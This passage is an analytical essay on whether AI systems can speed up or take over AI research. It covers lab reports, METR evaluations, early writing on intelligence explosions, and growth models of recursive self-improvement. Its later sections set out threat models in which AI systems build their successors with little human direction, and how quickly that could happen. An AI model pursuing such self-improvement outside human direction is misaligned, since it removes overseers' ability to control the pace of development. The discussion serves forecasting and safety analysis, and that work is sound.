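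Recent results also suggest rapid progress. Mythos Preview found twice as many insights as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast and say that recent models do far better than those of a year before. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were advancing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure. METR had already met this measurement problem in June, when its hardest software tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

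OpenAI's announcements are more optimistic than the outside tests. According to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), the company said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern usually works on questions that a supervisor has chosen, so this claim is compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol worked from a fairly loose prompt. A current model can therefore carry out a long training job without detailed instructions, but post-training a model with known techniques requires less invention than finding a better technique.

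The same article reports that Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its work with Claude. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much each decision mattered. In a project with 100 such decisions, a person might make only five, but those could include what to study and when to abandon the first approach. The personas agent made hundreds of sensible choices about code and experiments, but its paper failed largely because of a few bad ones.

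Google is more cautious. According to FutureSearch, the company reports in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon that the model has not reached Google's thresholds for automating or accelerating machine learning research.

The newest models have improved most on tasks with checkable answers. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026), METR found a substantial improvement, based mainly on the training speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain about the model's wider research abilities but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. These observations date from September 23, about seven weeks before METR published them, and concern an early version of the model.

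A similar gap appears in everyday work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two held the top places on its index of general capabilities.

The age of the tests is therefore a good reason to distrust their exact scores, especially the 15 percent and the 2 percent. It casts less doubt on the problem with judgement, because evaluators found versions of that problem in Claude models from April to November, while scores on well-defined tasks rose sharply. Developers may find it hard to train away, because they would need either experts who agree with one another or the results of thousands of finished projects to reward good choices of research project.

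## Whether wide reading is enough for self-redesign

The fourth premise of the argument for self-redesign is that combining existing knowledge is enough to design better AI. The people who first wrote about self-improving machines started instead from a machine that could think better than people, and gave less weight to what it had read.

### Knowledge, speed and quality of thought

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His conclusion depends heavily on this definition, because such a machine would already choose research questions better than people do. Good therefore had no need to ask whether a machine that had only read more than people could start the same process.

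In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished the speed of thought from its quality. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence. The first thinks as people do but much faster, the second combines many smaller minds, and the third thinks better than people do. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem are closest to the collective kind.

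Bostrom allowed that once a machine could understand text as well as a person, it could read a whole library very quickly and become much more capable without any change to its design. Language models followed a different order, because developers trained them on the library first and then found better ways to use what the models had stored. Either way, most of the gain comes only once, so a model that has already trained on much of the public web can't get the same benefit by reading it again.

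Bostrom also gave a simple formula for how fast such a machine would improve:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Wide reading can make the effort more skilled, but later improvements may still be harder to find than earlier ones.

### The case for premise 4

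Much progress in AI has come from combining known methods. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is an example. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 took attention from earlier work on translation, residual connections from image recognition and layer normalisation from a 2016 paper.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and models are already good at this kind of work. If so, a model could help design its successor without inventing the next transformer.

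Models can also share knowledge more easily than people can. When an engineer learns a new technique, each colleague has to learn it separately. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of a model that all start with the same knowledge, and each can read the others' notes as soon as they are written. But the copies also have the same blind spots.

Finally, no human team knows every subfield. A specialist in chip programming may never have read a paper on the statistics of training data, and a specialist in either field may not know the algebra behind fast matrix multiplication. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar material in mind. This is strong evidence that breadth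 is useful, though Claude was repairing a system rather than designing a better one.

### What reading leaves out

Some of the knowledge needed to build a leading model is unpublished, because the companies that train the best models keep most of their methods secret. Public training text therefore contains mainly what those companies chose to reveal about their methods. A company can partly solve this by giving its model access to the company's internal code and records.

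CoBench is a test Anthropic built from its past engineering problems. For each problem, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, messages and documents from before engineers solved it, and has to find the cause. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives scores from the company's August 2026 report: 54.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 percent for an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so the test is harder than the company's everyday work. Still, every model missed more than a third of the causes despite having access to the internal records.

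Reading also can't settle a question that nobody has answered correctly in writing. In a case Anthropic describes, an engineer asked Mythos Preview whether the company's software interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model answered that it did, then reversed its answer, quoting outdated documentation from memory. When the engineer told it to run a test, a single request showed that the first answer had been right.

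Most questions about training cost far more to test. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so laboratories have to repeat promising experiments at larger scale. For example, Anthropic reports that its agents developed a method for training a strong model with a weak supervisor that worked very well in a small experiment but did not transfer cleanly to production-sized models. The company's staff, working with capable models, already have far more new ideas than they can pursue, and a model that combined more papers would add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

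Somebody has to judge which ideas are worth testing. The transformer's inventors combined parts already described in the literature, but they also guessed that they could leave out recurrence, the word-by-word processing that most earlier language systems relied on. Reading could not have confirmed that guess before they tested it.

Anthropic has some evidence that models are getting better at such choices. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had followed an unhelpful direction, and had various models suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's in 51 percent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 percent. On another 127 occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. Because the 64 percent depends on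 which moments were chosen, the improvement between models is more informative. Anthropic suggests that models may learn research judgement as they learned to explain jokes, which they once did badly.

Premise 4 is false if taken literally. Combining existing knowledge can suggest improvements, but finding out which ones work takes experiments, computing power and judgement. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that a model with wide knowledge, the means to run experiments and people to set the direction can produce many of the small improvements that make up most progress. How much these improvements speed up the whole process depends on the work that remains slow.

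### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 60 go on coding and analysis and 40 on waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times as fast, they take 6 days and the project takes 46. It now runs about 2.2 times as fast, not ten times. In general, if a share *p* of the time speeds up *s* times:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

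This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl developed in the 1960s for programs that run only partly in parallel. Even if coding and analysis took no time instead of 60 days, the 40 days of waiting would remain, so the project could run at most 2.5 times as fast.

Anthropic met such a bottleneck when models began to write most of its code and people could not review it quickly enough. Claude now checks proposed changes as well, and the company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Automating part of the slow work raises *p*. If *p* rose from 0.6 to 0.8, a tenfold speed-up of that share would make the whole project 3.6 times as fast, and the maximum speed-up would rise from 2.5 times to 5 times.

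### Whether labour can replace computing power

The bottleneck formula assumes that people go on doing research in the same way when some of the work becomes cheap. In practice, a laboratory with almost free coding and analysis could check for bugs before each training run, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from small models. Economists use a more general formula for this:

overall speed-up = (*p* × *s*^*ρ* + (1 − *p*))^(1 ÷ *ρ*)

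The number *ρ* (rho) describes how easily one input can replace another. At −1, the result is the same as in the bottleneck formula, and values closer to zero mean that replacement is easier. With *p* = 0.6, the results are:

| Value of *ρ* | Tenfold speed-up of *p* | Unlimited speed-up of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| −0.5 | 2.9 times | 6.3 times |
| −0.2 | 3.5 times | 98 times |

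A tenfold speed-up gives fairly similar results in all three cases, so it is hard to tell from laboratories' experience so far which is right. The results differ enormously only when AI can do an almost unlimited amount of the researchers' work.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their first model, labour replaced it easily. In their second, which accounted for experiments becoming larger as the leading models grow, the two were complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. The data cover only four companies, and the answer depends on whether small experiments are good enough guides to large models.

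### When improvements speed up further improvement

Neither formula includes feedback, in which a better AI system does better research and so produces a still better system. A common model of this is:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(−*b*) × *R*^*c*

*A* is capability, often measured by how efficiently software uses its chips. *R* is research effort and *k* is a constant. When *b* is larger, the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster, and when *c* is larger, extra effort helps more. Usually *c* is less than 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

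Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* gives:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*c* − *b*)

Growth accelerates only if *c*/*b* exceeds 1. If the ratio is 1, capability grows at a steady percentage rate. If it is below 1, capability still rises, but the percentage rate falls.

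A ratio above 1 doesn't necessarily mean a sudden explosion. Suppose *b* is 0.5, *c* is 0.6 and capability takes 12 months to double. The next doubling takes 12 × 2^(−0.1), or about 11.2 months, and the one after that takes 10.4. In theory, capability would become infinite after about 15 years, though physical limits would stop it much sooner. If *c* were 1, making the ratio 2, this would take under three and a half years.

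Estimates of the ratio vary widely. 2020 figures from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply about 0.3 for the whole American economy and 5 for computer chips. Despite the high ratio, chip progress did not explode, because people did most of the research and their number did not grow in proportion to chip speed. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program. For AI software, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, with a central estimate of 1.2. Progress would accelerate at the high end of that range and slow down at the low end.

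Adding AI researchers does not add computing power for experiments, so effective research effort may rise more slowly than capability. If *R* grows only as *A*^*q*, the process accelerates only if *q* × *c*/*b* exceeds 1. With the central estimate of 1.2 for *c*/*b* and a *q* of 0.8, the product is 0.96, just below that threshold. A small disagreement about how well labour replaces computing power can therefore reverse the forecast.

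### Productivity and progress at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how much AI speeds up its own research. In March 2026 it asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

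People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be very unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when they had taken 19 percent longer, though those tools were much weaker than today's. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because it was small, and that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

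A fourfold gain in productivity would make models improve less than four times as fast. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview less than doubled the overall pace of progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. According to Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, progress speeds up less than productivity mainly because researchers find the easiest ideas first and all their experiments share the same limited computing power.

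Anthropic did not publish the full calculation, but its two figures give a rough idea of the relationship. Suppose progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold gain doubles it. The power is then:

ln 2 ÷ ln 40 ≈ 0.19

A fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3 times.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of AI development. The August report describes such a doubling as a possible early warning of a far more extreme process, in which the effective scale of AI development would grow by a factor of between one thousand and ten billion within a year. In September, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling due to AI. It was less confident than in earlier reports because its models had outgrown its most concrete tests and it was seeing early signs of acceleration. It also warned that its indicators lag, so it could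 miss a very recent change.

Anthropic's main measure of progress is its models' score on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score jumped with Mythos Preview in April, and after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the jump to human research done without significant help from AI. In September it still interpreted the jump as a one-time gain, after which models had gone back to improving at the old rate. The data could not rule out a lasting acceleration, because the margin of error on Mythos 5.1's score of about 162 ran from 158 to 169.

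METR reached a different conclusion in November, after studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff for 11 weeks. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), METR found that the score had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged that faster growth in training computation could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this.

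METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and for less when it began. On that guess, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures from April. If progress rises as productivity to the power of 0.19, a 1.7-fold speed-up would require people to be about 17 times as productive as without AI. Productivity may have risen far above fourfold in six months, progress may depend more on researchers' output than Anthropic thought, or METR's guess may be too high. The index adds to the uncertainty because most of its tests have clear goals and checkable answers, so a model could gain many points without getting much better at choosing research directions.

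### How forecasters and laboratories read the evidence

METR's report changed several forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had barely changed their predictions in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, where their preferred method was based on how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such AI researchers would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had previously given a 50 percent chance of one arriving before 2029.

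Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly among the causes. The company had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's results as showing that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. METR's central estimate is so close to the threshold that the evidence can support either conclusion.

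Cotra also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the feedback model, this requires *c*/*b* to stay well above 1 even though the supply of chips grows more slowly than the AI workforce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that do the same in turn. But a bottleneck may not be visible until the work around it is much faster, as the table of speed-ups shows.

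The laboratories agree that AI is speeding up their work, but differ in how far they expect this to go. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems. In December 2025, OpenAI had said the process could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for deliberately slowing progress, partly because of its speed since about the summer.

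Google DeepMind has been more cautious. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said it remained to be seen whether AI systems could improve themselves without people involved. He expected coding and mathematics to be easier to automate than the natural sciences, and thought that coming up with the right question was harder still.

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because good judgement requires an entirely new design or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, which Anthropic thinks its evidence favours, AI does most of the development while people continue to set the direction. In the third, AI systems build their successors on their own, with computing power as the main limit on speed. Wide reading and synthesis would be very valuable in the second future even if models never developed good research judgement, because each person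 could direct far more work.

Sceptics doubt that the third future follows from the second. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) challenges the idea that a fast takeoff should be expected. Naam, a futurist, had argued in 2014 that creating a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard, which means a large *b* in the feedback model. Anthropic's faster progress doesn't refute this, since the models so far have only helped human researchers and the company has also been adding staff and chips. If Naam is right, progress should level off as the easier improvements run out, even with many more AI researchers at work.
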